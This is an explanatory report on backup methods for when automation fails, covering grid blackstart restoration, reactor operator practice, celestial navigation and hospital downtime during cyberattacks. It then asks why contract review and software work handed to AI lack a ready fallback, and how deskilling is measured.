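Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a widespread blackout they cannot get it from the grid, so operators have to rebuild the system from the few generators that can start without outside power. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005) requires grid companies to plan this process in advance. The process goes roughly as follows.

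1. **Start a blackstart unit.** This is a generator that can start, or keep running, without outside power.
2. **Energise a cranking path.** Operators open and close switches to create a route from the blackstart unit to a larger power station. They keep other equipment off the route so that the small unit can support it.
3. **Start the larger station and add customers.** A generator needs demand to run steadily, so operators connect blocks of customers in amounts that keep frequency and voltage within limits.
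4. **Build up an island.** The result is a small, working grid, isolated from everything else. Operators may build several at once in different places.
5. **Synchronise the islands.** Before joining two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency and the timing of their current. Closing the switch at the wrong moment can damage equipment or shut both islands down.
6. **Return to normal control.** The company reconnects with its neighbours and hands the balancing of supply and demand back to the organisation that normally does it.

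The third step requires care because the same change in power moves the frequency of a small grid far more than that of a large one. In 2003, a sudden change of 1,000 megawatts would have moved the frequency of the eastern North American grid by only about 0.03 hertz, according to the Task Force. An island fed by one small generator could collapse if operators connected one district too many.

The plan must also set out how the company will restore outside power to nuclear plants as a priority, since they need it for safety systems even after their reactors have shut down. Under the standard, restoration ends when operators can choose which customers to reconnect next without worrying about frequency or voltage, which may be long before the last homes get their power back.

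### How operators rehearse a restoration

No company can black out a region for practice, so NERC has it rehearse the parts separately.

| What | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Restoration plan | Review every year; verify at least every five years, using real events, computer simulations or tests |
| Blackstart units | Test at least once every three calendar years |
| System operators | Restoration training every year, with no set number of hours; drills when the regional coordinator requests them |
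| Staff who start blackstart units | At least two hours of training every two calendar years |
| Field staff with restoration tasks outside their normal work | At least two hours of training every two calendar years |

In the equipment test, the unit must start while disconnected from the grid, or show that it can keep running without it, and staff must confirm that it can power the equipment it would have to energise. They record how long it took to start. If a unit's capabilities change in a way that affects the plan, its owner must report the change within 24 hours.

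Technicians get lighter training than system operators, who must cover each main part of the process every year, including building cranking paths and synchronising. Two hours every two years can remind a technician where the procedure is kept and what her role would be, but it is unlikely to make her quick at an unfamiliar switching sequence at night, with managers waiting on the phone. That much training may be enough if she has written instructions and someone experienced directing her, but the standard sets hours for these staff and does not require a performance test.

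FERC and NERC have jointly examined restoration plans since 2014, as T&D World's *Grateful, Not Dead* reports, and have studied whether blackstart units will remain available as the grid changes. Even a sound plan can become outdated if the power station it relies on closes. NERC also runs GridEx, a large exercise every two years in which utilities and government bodies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks. GridEx rehearses cooperation between organisations more than the skills of individual operators.

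The most recent large test of restoration came on 28 April 2025, when a rapid series of voltage problems and generator shutdowns blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Spanish operators rebuilt their grid partly with power from France and Morocco and partly from hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power. Portugal's only neighbour was also blacked out, so Portuguese operators began with a hydroelectric station and a gas-fired plant. Portugal had its transmission grid back at around midnight and Spain by about four the next morning, both well under a day after the collapse. The recovery supports keeping blackstart units and plans ready, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from training and how much from neighbours' power and plentiful hydroelectricity. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, the Spanish and Portuguese operators also knew immediately that the grid was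 down.

### Reactor operators' practice floor

Nuclear regulators have stricter rules on recent practice than grid regulators do. US federal regulations 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59, summarised by Gan and Gan, require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short loses active status and must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Every operator must also take an operating test and practise handling specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary.

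The required shifts keep an operator familiar with the plant as it currently is, including equipment that engineers have changed and faults that colleagues are watching. But the instruments usually work and nothing goes wrong, so an operator could complete all seven shifts without once having to manage without a tool. Operators get that practice in the annual exercises. If an analyst's ordinary work consists of reading AI output, requiring a minimum number of ordinary working hours would do little to prepare them to work without it.

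The supervised return is the part other organisations most often lack. A company that discovers an employee is out of practice usually has to choose between letting her carry on and taking her off the work. The nuclear rule adds a third option, in which she does the real job for a fixed time beside someone whose skills are current. The company must keep enough people current to supervise, so this becomes impossible if everyone lapses together.

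We know less about how well these particular numbers work. As with hand-flying, the evidence does not isolate the effect of practice, and Gan and Gan note that it also does not show how long retraining takes to restore a skill. Seven shifts a quarter is a regulator's judgment of how much is enough, and a company that used the figure for other work would still have to test its own staff.

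## How ships and hospitals keep a slower method in reserve

A pilot who disconnects the autopilot does the same job the machine was doing. Other backups use a slower method that does not depend on the system that failed. Navigators can find a ship's position from the stars when satellite positioning fails, and hospital staff can treat patients using paper records when their computers go down.

### Finding a position without satellites

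A navigator uses a sextant to measure how high the sun or a star stands above the horizon, and notes the exact time. An almanac lists the spot on Earth directly beneath that body at that moment. The measured height gives the ship's distance from the spot, which puts the ship somewhere on a line the navigator can draw on the chart. Measuring two or three bodies gives lines that cross at the ship's position. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the measured height moves a line by one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), and a clock four seconds wrong can shift the position by up to another mile. A skilled navigator usually gets within a mile or two, while GPS is normally accurate to a few metres.

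The US Naval Academy taught celestial navigation for more than a century and stopped in 1998. *Naval Academy Reinstates Teaching of Celestial Navigation* (HughPickens.com) describes midshipmen as relieved, because the calculations were difficult and required an almanac and volumes of tables. Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that the Navy ended all such training in 2006 and restored it for ship navigators in 2011. The academy resumed teaching it in 2015 because without it, one of its officers told reporters, "there's no backup" (Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*). Press reports stressed cyberattacks, but the Navy thought electrical faults and satellite malfunctions were more likely. The new teaching was only a three-hour part of a broader course, and the magazine Ocean Navigator pointed out that it left out the core work of a celestial navigator.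 An instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, shared materials to help rebuild the course, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015).

An independent method can also expose a false reading. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that navigators use the stars to check GPS and the gyrocompass as well as to replace them. A GPS receiver that has lost its signal shows no position, but one that is picking up a counterfeit signal shows a believable wrong position, which is a silent failure. An officer who takes a star sight will find that the two positions disagree, although a method accurate to two miles cannot reveal an error of 300 metres. Someone has to take the sight while GPS still seems to be working, and the check is not independent if the navigator's only clock takes its time from GPS.

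### Running a hospital on paper

A navigator can take a new measurement of the ship's position with a sextant, but hospital staff who switch to blank paper forms still need the information stored in their computers. Hospitals keep each patient's history, test results, medicines and orders in an electronic health record, which exchanges data with the laboratory, the pharmacy and the scanners. Their backup, which staff call a downtime procedure, therefore needs a copy of those records and people to carry information between departments.

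Switching to a backup starts with a decision to stop using the computers, which can be difficult to make. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour outage in an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London. The unit had prepared two fallbacks. If only the main server failed, staff could open an offline chart from any computer on the network. If the whole network failed, they could print charts from designated backup computers, each connected to its own printer. Diagnosis was slow because parts of the network kept working, which made it hard to tell which failure had occurred, and because there was no hospital-wide plan. In a cyberattack, managers may make the decision for everyone. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that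 the University of Mississippi Medical Center shut down all its IT systems as a precaution in February 2026.

Staff then read from the offline copies. These stop at the last update, so doctors and nurses have to record everything that happens afterwards by hand, including new orders for medicines and tests. *When all computers shut down*, an account of an attack on a general hospital, recommends keeping sets of blank records in every department, with templates for all scenarios. Staff must also identify each patient without the computer's help. Laboratory workers at one attacked hospital reported more specimens with the wrong name or case number, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026). This review covers 59 studies from 13 countries, as well as Reddit posts by patients and staff.

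Runners carry the paper orders and blood samples to the laboratory and bring back the results. After an attack on the hospital company Prospect Medical Holdings, an adviser to the American Hospital Association said that hospitals in this position have people carry records between departments and watch equipment that computers normally monitor (TRT World's *Cyberattack paralyses hospitals, healthcare in several US states*). Phones, pagers and the pneumatic tubes that carry samples can fail too. Straw and colleagues found that nurses handed out bells and whistles so that patients could call for help, and a clinician reported a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test used to diagnose heart attacks.

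Because all this takes longer, the hospital treats fewer patients. It asks ambulances to go elsewhere and postpones elective care, meaning treatment that staff can schedule. The Mississippi centre closed all 35 of its clinics and cancelled elective procedures but kept its emergency rooms open. In October 2026, a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, sent critical patients elsewhere but also kept its emergency room open (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026). The following month, a New Hampshire hospital diverted ambulances and postponed elective care during a suspected attack (Topping, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, 2026).

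When the computers return, staff have to enter the paper records into them while new patients keep arriving. An omission can do harm later. If nobody enters a dose recorded on paper, the electronic record looks complete but is wrong, and the next doctor has no reason to doubt it.

### What happens to patients

The strongest evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay of the University of Minnesota. They linked 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state, leaving out close neighbours because those would have received diverted patients. Attacked hospitals tended to be larger and less rural, but nothing about a hospital consistently predicted when its attack would come, so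 the researchers could treat the timing as close to random.

The number of patients fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week of an attack, depending on the department, and recovered within three weeks. Arrivals by ambulance fell by 26 percent. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 percent, more than for any other outpatient service. The whole drop in admissions in these data came from patients who had not been scheduled, although hospital announcements during attacks usually mention elective surgery.

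To study deaths, the team looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because hospitals can divert sicker patients once an attack starts, which changes who is admitted. In-hospital deaths in this group rose by 0.77 percentage points against one comparison group and 1.2 points against another, or about one extra death for every 80 to 130 patients. The smaller estimate was just short of statistical significance. In the 31 attacks where the press had reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, the rise was larger, at 1.3 to 1.9 points. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the published version of the study, puts the relative increase at 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Straw and colleagues report that the team estimated a total of 69 to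 76 extra deaths among Medicare patients over the six years.

However, the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. If the attacks had killed many patients who would otherwise have lived for months, that figure should have risen too, unless chance variation hid it. Some of the extra deaths may have been deaths of very ill patients who would have died within weeks anyway.

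A ransomware attack on one hospital can also disrupt others nearby. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied a month-long attack in May 2021 on four San Diego hospitals, using records from two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked.

| Measure | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
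|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Suspected-stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Hours of ambulance diversion per day, county total | 27 | 47 | 31 |

The two departments protected urgent stroke care, scanning and treating patients as fast as before even as more people gave up waiting. Cardiac arrest patients may have fared worse. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, in which the share of patients who survived an arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. These figures cover one attack and an uncommon emergency, so they rest on few patients. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring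 hospitals across all the attacks they studied, but an average over every Medicare patient could easily miss harm to the few who need treatment within minutes.

Short disruptions do less measurable damage. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread through Britain's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 percent fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no significant change in activity across the service as a whole. Dameff and colleagues note that the same analysis found no difference in mortality, and that the attack was over in less than a day.

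The 2021 attack on Ireland's health service was much worse. It disabled all the clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a paper on heart-lung machine security. Straw and colleagues describe a study of five Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy the attack interrupted. Doctors give radiotherapy in a series of small doses, and a gap in the series lets tumour cells multiply again. Radiotherapy has no paper substitute, so these patients could only wait or go elsewhere. The study illustrates how an outage harms patients, but five cases cannot show how many were harmed.

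On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and someone had to repair each one in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), covers 2,232 US hospitals that used the same brand of health record and reports disruptions at 759 of them, or 34 percent. Most recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent of those timed by the address scans took more than two days. Of the 1,098 failed services the team examined, 239 directly affected patient care, including access to medical scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. The address scans detect whether a system responds, but they do not measure how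 well staff coped without it or whether any patient was harmed.

Underreporting affects most of this evidence. Straw and colleagues point out that hospitals normally log medical errors in the same computer systems that an attack disables. Some staff also wrote on Reddit that they had been discouraged from reporting problems, though few Reddit posts can be checked. The review therefore catalogues 316 kinds and instances of harm without estimating how often any of them occurs.

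### Drills, and staff who have never used paper

US health authorities publish the SAFER guides, checklists that hospitals and doctors' practices can use to assess their own records systems. One of them, *Contingency Planning* (2024), covers planned and unplanned periods when electronic records are unavailable. The Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime* lists recommendations including keeping paper forms on hand, having a procedure for identifying patients, and training and testing staff on downtime and recovery.

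Hospitals that treat Medicare and Medicaid patients must also follow federal emergency rules. The rules, reproduced by LeadingAge, an association of care providers, require a hospital to plan for all hazards and to update its plan at least every two years. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* lists the training and testing requirements, which include two exercises a year. The rules' breadth is a weakness here, because a hospital could spend both exercises on a flood and a mass-casualty accident and never rehearse the loss of its records.

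Hospitals' actual practice is harder to establish. Doctors in Mississippi had practiced working without computers before their cyberattack, but Straw and colleagues report that clinical teams across several countries had treated cybersecurity as a secondary issue until they were hit. Tully and colleagues call downtime procedures "frequently underprepared for". These accounts come mostly from hospitals that suffered a failure, so they may not be typical.

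The details of a drill matter as much as its frequency. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that prepared for a planned outage by handing out guides, training doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and running mock prescriptions through an emergency system. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes an exercise in which staff at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea took seven simulated patients from registration to payment on a virtual copy of the hospital. That exercise assumed that the network and internal messaging still worked. In the attack described in *When all computers shut down*, staff lost their email and the contact lists stored on hospital computers, so a team that had practised only with working messaging would have lost the tool it relied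 on most.

A growing share of staff have never learned to work on paper. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which resident doctors trained entirely on digital systems struggled to switch to paper. On nursing forums, younger nurses described distress that they felt older colleagues, who adapted more easily, did not understand. This is never-skilling, and the older nurses who can cover for it are dwindling in number, like Norsk Hydro's retirees.

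Staff can quickly learn to fill in paper forms, which replace the computer record fairly well. It is harder to replace the checks and calculations that the software did in the background, which staff must do themselves. Intensive care units often leave dose calculations and the interpretation of trends to computers, and Straw and colleagues found cancer doctors reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory. They also cite evidence that if staff missed an allergy at admission, nobody was likely to catch it later on the ward.

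### Less work, in an agreed order

A hospital working on paper treats fewer patients, so paper works as a fallback only if other hospitals can take the rest. McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits across the whole local market stayed level during attacks because neighbouring hospitals took almost all the displaced patients. Sending patients elsewhere is harder in rural areas, where Straw and colleagues report that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far away as in cities. It is also harder when one faulty update disables many hospitals on the same morning. A plan to run at reduced volume should therefore specify how many patients the hospital can treat, for how long, and who will take the rest.

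Postponed work also accumulates. After an attack in New Zealand, the number of patients waiting four months for elective surgery rose by 25 percent, according to Straw and colleagues, and some conditions that were minor when the surgeon postponed the operation can become inoperable. A treatment is called elective because staff can schedule it, so the label is a poor guide to how long the patient can safely wait.

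Hospitals therefore need to decide beforehand what to drop first. Immediately after an attack on one cancer centre, outpatient visits fell by 41 percent and visits for chemotherapy and other infusions fell by 63 percent. The staff adopted a tiered system that gave priority to patients in danger of organ damage or in worsening pain. A hospital in Israel that could not open its patient lists treated whoever arrived. That favours people who are well enough to travel and know to come, and it misses those the hospital would normally have called in. *When all computers shut down* recommends placing a senior doctor at every station to weigh such choices, including whether a scan or blood test is worth the effort it now takes. Those doctors can follow an order of priority only if they know who is waiting, so a hospital needs a recent patient list that marks the most urgent cases and is printed or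 stored somewhere that does not fail with everything else.

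## Why work handed to AI has no ready-made fallback

Hospitals can go back to paper because doctors used paper charts long before they had computers. A legal team that now reviews contracts with AI has a fallback that is weaker in every part than it looks, even though lawyers read contracts without AI until recently.

Suppose five lawyers check the contracts that suppliers send to a company. They upload each contract to an AI tool, which compares it with the company's usual terms, lists the risks and drafts changes. A lawyer reviews the result and sends it back to the supplier. The table compares this team with an airline crew on the four parts of a backup and on the volume of work, which matters much more for the lawyers than for the pilots.

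| | Crew that loses its autopilot | Legal team that loses its AI, or gets bad output from it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | An alarm sounds | An outage is obvious, but a wrong answer looks like a right one |
| Fallback mode | Several lower levels of automation | Reading the contract from the beginning |
| Volume | The same number of passengers | A fraction of the usual contracts |
| People | Pilots who all learned to fly by hand | Some lawyers who have never reviewed a contract alone |
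| Practice | A bad landing shows at once | A bad clause may show in years, or never |

### Wrong answers without an alarm

An autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects, and some aircraft systems have limits that pilots know in advance. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing, which has a certified maximum crosswind. Language models have no comparable limits. A model may handle one type of contract badly and still write about it as fluently as about any other. The reasons it gives may also be invalid, so reading them doesn't settle whether the answer is right.

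A general reminder to check citations is a poor substitute for an alarm because it doesn't show a lawyer which citation is false. In 2026 an English judge admonished the law firm Pinsent Masons over inaccurate material that a junior lawyer had produced with an AI tool. Joanna Goodman reports in the Law Gazette that the judge had access to the chat transcript, which contained repeated reminders to check citations.

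Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a data scientist in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving AI-invented material, which held 1,598 entries on 9 June 2026. David Howorth of the contract-software company Avvoka argues, in a post that Goodman quotes, that a genuine, plausible clause that is wrong for the deal is harder to spot. Such a clause looks like competent work and might have been right in another contract.

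Omissions are harder still to notice, because someone who reads a list of three sensible risks can't tell from it that there should have been five. Waisberg (2025), in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, describes a test in which a human lawyer found a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise that one customer will get terms at least as good as any other's, but three of four generative AI tools missed it. Waisberg runs a rival software company, and the tools dated from early 2025, but omissions also appear in newer tests. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small model specialised in Japanese law that was asked to list the risks in a clause, suggest negotiating points and propose better wording. Even after extra training on contracts, its answers covered only 24 percent of the points on checklists based on official commentary. Another AI model did the marking, and larger models would probably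 score higher.

Asking a second AI model and looking for disagreement can fail to alert the team to a mistake, as *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) shows. The study hid clauses from real contracts, described a dispute that each clause would settle, and asked people and six AI models what the clause provided. In one dispute, a bottle maker had produced extra bottles because a tea company forecast that it would need them, and the tea company then refused to take them. In all 84 runs, the models correctly answered that the bottle maker could demand payment but gave the wrong price, and 81 runs gave the same wrong answer. People did much better. A second model would have confirmed the mistake, much as FirstEnergy's standby server in 2003 took over the same stalled alarm program.

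The team also can't rely on how sure the model sounds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models reported 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better at judging their own accuracy, but a lawyer would need evidence for the particular tool and type of contract before she treated its confidence as a sign that an answer was right.

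### No partial setting

A crew that distrusts one part of the automation can switch off that part and keep the rest. The legal team's tool reads the contract, weighs the terms and drafts the changes in one step. If it misreads a total annual limit of £1 million on the supplier's liability as £1 million per claim, its risk rating and proposed wording will both rest on that error, so they will agree with each other. The lawyer can't turn off the faulty reading and keep the drafting, so she has to correct the result by hand or start again from the contract.

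Some newer systems do have separate stages. Goodman describes Lavern, a free platform in which one AI agent collects the facts of a case, others debate the approach, and another creates documents that go through ten rounds of checking before a person reviews them. In principle a lawyer could do one of those stages herself. But an executive at Legora, which sells legal AI, told Goodman that the profession is moving towards agents that carry out whole workflows under a lawyer's oversight. A lawyer who sees only the end of the process gets no practice at the earlier stages.

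The team could invent its own partial settings. The AI might only mark the important clauses for the lawyers to judge, or the lawyers might decide what to change and let the AI write the wording. Either would fall between full reliance on the tool and none, but the lawyers would have to work out the method and try it before they needed it.

### Work resized to AI speed

An aircraft flown by hand carries as many passengers as before, but a legal team without its AI handles far fewer contracts. If a review takes three hours by hand and 45 minutes with AI, including the lawyer's check, five lawyers with 120 hours each per month could review 800 contracts with the tool and 200 without it. That 75 percent loss of capacity is far larger than the drop in patients at the US hospitals hit by ransomware. The team could send some contracts to outside law firms, but those firms may depend on the same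 AI provider.

The gap could be larger. *Parthenon Law* (2026) estimates that an AI system needs about ten minutes for a legal matter that takes a human lawyer 12.6 hours on average. The paper still classes the system as a draft assistant, and its rough estimate leaves out the time needed to review the output, so the real gap is smaller for contracts that need more checking.

Researchers have measured the change more carefully in software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company counted output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 802 developers there, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3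 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

AI may not account for the whole rise. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the gain from AI was about 1.5 times. They also consider the company an upper bound, because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

If the company lost those tools, its developers might return to 21 pull requests a month, but they would have to maintain a codebase that had changed since 2025 and included a large amount of AI-written code that no colleague had read. Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, and the share reviewed by a human had fallen from 89 to 68 percent.

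Some work would not exist without AI. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have attempted it without AI. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his estimate is not independent.

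A team that lost its AI could postpone a project like this, but it would still have to maintain the finished code. Sumner planned for that by keeping the new code close to the old, so that engineers who knew the original could maintain it. A freer rewrite might have produced tidier Rust, but it would have made the team's existing knowledge less useful.

### People who never learned, and tools that do better

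A lawyer who joined a team after it adopted AI may only ever have corrected the AI's output. If the AI fails, an experienced colleague must teach her the job while the backlog grows. The AI may also now do parts of the job better than even the experienced lawyers do.

Arbel and Hoffman's comparison is clean because the correct answer was whatever the parties had actually signed. Respondents chose from four options, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Ordinary people averaged 55 percent correct, a group of 48 lawyers and judges averaged 59 percent, and the AI models averaged 88 percent. The lawyers had a median of 18.5 years in practice, but the researchers recruited them through alumni contacts, and the main test used only three contracts. On the bottle contract, the models only matched ordinary people, and the lawyers did worse than both.

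The models succeeded partly by relying on how such deals usually go. They scored 68 percent when given only the contract's title, and 60 percent when the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side. A reviewer should therefore be most careful with unusual terms, although Arbel and Hoffman report that the models outscored every human group on those too.

Other tests found similar results. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 professors wrote answers to questions that contract-law students might ask, then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, and flagged 3.5 percent of the AI's answers as harmful to students' learning, against 12 percent of their colleagues'. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same authors, in which AI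 models reviewed contracts at least as accurately as junior lawyers and outsourcing firms, and in less time. In a drafting benchmark reported in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025), experienced lawyers produced reliable work in 56.7 percent of tasks, and several AI tools did as well or better.

A backup can be worse than the machine and still be worth having, as a star sight is to a navigator without GPS. A lawyer working alongside an AI has the harder task of deciding when to overrule it. If the lawyer scores 59 percent and the model 88 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, only the lawyer would be right about 7 percent of the time and only the model about 36 percent. When just one of them is right, it is the model in about five cases out of six. A lawyer who overruled the model every time she disagreed would therefore make the team's work worse.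 She needs to know which questions the model handles badly, such as the price of the bottles.

### Practice without feedback

People improve with practice when they can see how well they did. A pilot feels a bad landing and the aircraft records it, but a lawyer who accepts a bad clause usually doesn't find out. Alex Smith of the legal-software company iManage told Goodman that opponents tend to catch AI errors in court, while errors in contracts stay hidden until something goes wrong. Many bad clauses never cause trouble because the event they cover never happens, so the lawyer who approved one may go on approving others like it.

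Deskilling is just as hard to see as it happens. Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University told Communications of the ACM that it will be visible only in hindsight. Monthly reviews done without AI might keep a lawyer's skill from fading, but if nobody checks them, the team won't know whether she is improving or repeating the same mistakes.

Software gives faster feedback, because a program can fail a test within minutes. Yet Bun's test suite, with more than a million checks, did not prevent 19 known errors in the new version. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, so a person comparing the two versions could easily have missed them too. In one study, He and colleagues found that developers did not reverse a larger share of changes as human review decreased. They warn that the share of reversed changes does not capture defects, outages or code that is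 hard to maintain.

Contracts have no test suite, but lawyers can practise on documents with known answers. *ContractScrub* is a set of contracts that experienced lawyers wrote to test how well AI finds drafting errors, such as misused defined terms. *Thomson* (2026), which uses it to evaluate a legal model, reports that it has 3,014 items across 44 contracts. Each contract sets its own conventions, so a marker can decide what counts as an error without consulting outside law. Arbel and Hoffman's method of hiding a negotiated clause also gives a definite answer, but it calls for judgment rather than careful proofreading. Neither shows whether accepting a particular clause was a good business decision.

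### Where control and judgment overlap

Older automation has some of the same problems. Grid operators also lose analysis when their computers fail, and FirstEnergy's alarms stopped without warning. A second set of tools, which the grid industry uses during outages, would also work for the legal team, but a second AI could make the same errors as the first, as the models did with the price of the bottles.

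Pilots depend on judgment too, and the skills that suffered in Casner's study were mental ones. Aviation's experience is therefore more relevant to contract review than it might seem to someone who thinks of flying as a physical skill.

Lawyers also make mistakes that go unnoticed. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* describes notes, a form of bond, from a large technology company. As literally worded, the notes would start earning interest only on the day they matured, thirty years after issue. Spellbook sells AI contract tools and so has a stake in the 60 percent figure, but the example shows that a serious mistake can get through human drafting and review. A fair test of the AI would compare it with the lawyers who would replace it.

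Most professionals also worked without AI until recently. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey from late 2025 in which 21 percent of US workers said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16 percent a year earlier. At the software company, AI wrote almost none of the pull requests before 2025. Many organisations therefore still have people who know how to do the work without AI, along with the checklists and old files they used. That is a good starting point for a fallback, but, as with Norsk Hydro's retirees, it will not last.

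### Producing and checking

The legal team may want to keep two different skills. During an outage, the team would need to work from the contract and write the list of risks and changes itself. When the AI fails silently, the team would need to find the errors in a finished list.

Skill at producing work does not guarantee skill at checking it. The small Japanese-law model that covered 24 percent of the checklist points when reviewing clauses scored 83 percent when drafting contracts from a list of agreed terms. The two scores measure different things, and the drafting test used only six contracts, so the size of the gap means little. Sumner deliberately separated the two jobs by having some copies of Claude write the code and others review it. The reviewers were told to find reasons the changes were wrong, and they saw only the changes, so the writer's reasoning could not persuade them.

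A legal team reviewing contracts without AI is most like a hospital working on paper, because it has to decide in advance which contracts cannot wait. The comparison is weaker where the AI clearly does better work than the lawyers, because postponing a routine contract may then be safer than reviewing it by hand. Keeping everyone able to review contracts by hand at full speed would be expensive, and a few people may be enough to handle the urgent ones.

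Checking the AI's work resembles the job of the pilot monitoring, or of a navigator who takes a star sight while GPS still seems to work. The lawyers have an advantage over FirstEnergy's operators, who could not see their own power lines, because the lawyers can read the contract without the AI. If the tool reports that a supplier may end the agreement with 30 days' notice, a lawyer can look up the clause in less than a minute.

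However, checking is also the first skill to suffer as workload grows. At the software company, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while approvals without comment held at about half. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell, whether or not the pull requests showed signs of AI use. The share of non-AI pull requests that a human reviewed stayed at about 80 percent. The share for AI pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. So reviewers were still approving most changes, but they seem to have been paying less attention to each one. Lawyers feel the same pressure. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human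 Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that 35 percent of those surveyed said easier verification would do the most to increase their use of AI.

Easier verification would mostly help a lawyer catch the errors that are visible in an AI's contract review. She can check what the AI wrote by looking up each clause it mentions. To find what it left out, she has to read the whole contract and know what a contract of that kind should contain, which takes most of the skill needed to write the review herself. A team that plans only to check its AI's work therefore still needs some people who can do the work without it.

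## How people perform when AI help is taken away

Researchers have begun to test whether people can still do a job unaided after relying on AI for it. The results are mixed. High-school students who practised mathematics with a chatbot did worse in an exam taken without it than classmates who had practised without one. But call-centre agents who lost their AI assistant during outages still worked faster than they had before they got it.

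### Three causes of a drop

Part of any drop in performance comes from losing the tool itself. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the immediate difference between performance with and without a tool the tool-removal cost. In the contract-review example, a lawyer would get through only a quarter as many contracts from the first day of an outage, even if her skills had not declined since the tool arrived.

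To learn whether an AI tool has changed the people who use it, researchers have to test everyone without AI and compare people who had been using it with people who had not. If the AI users do worse, there are three possible causes.

People may have lost the habit of working unaided, or the motivation to do it. A lawyer used to getting a list of risks within seconds may give up on a forty-page contract that she is able to analyse. People should recover from this kind of loss after some days of working without help. To detect it, researchers can count how often people give up, separately from how often they are wrong, or test the same people again later.

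People who perform worse when AI help is taken away may have lost the skill, which is called deskilling. To detect this, researchers need to measure experienced workers' unaided performance before the tool is introduced and again after months or years of using it.

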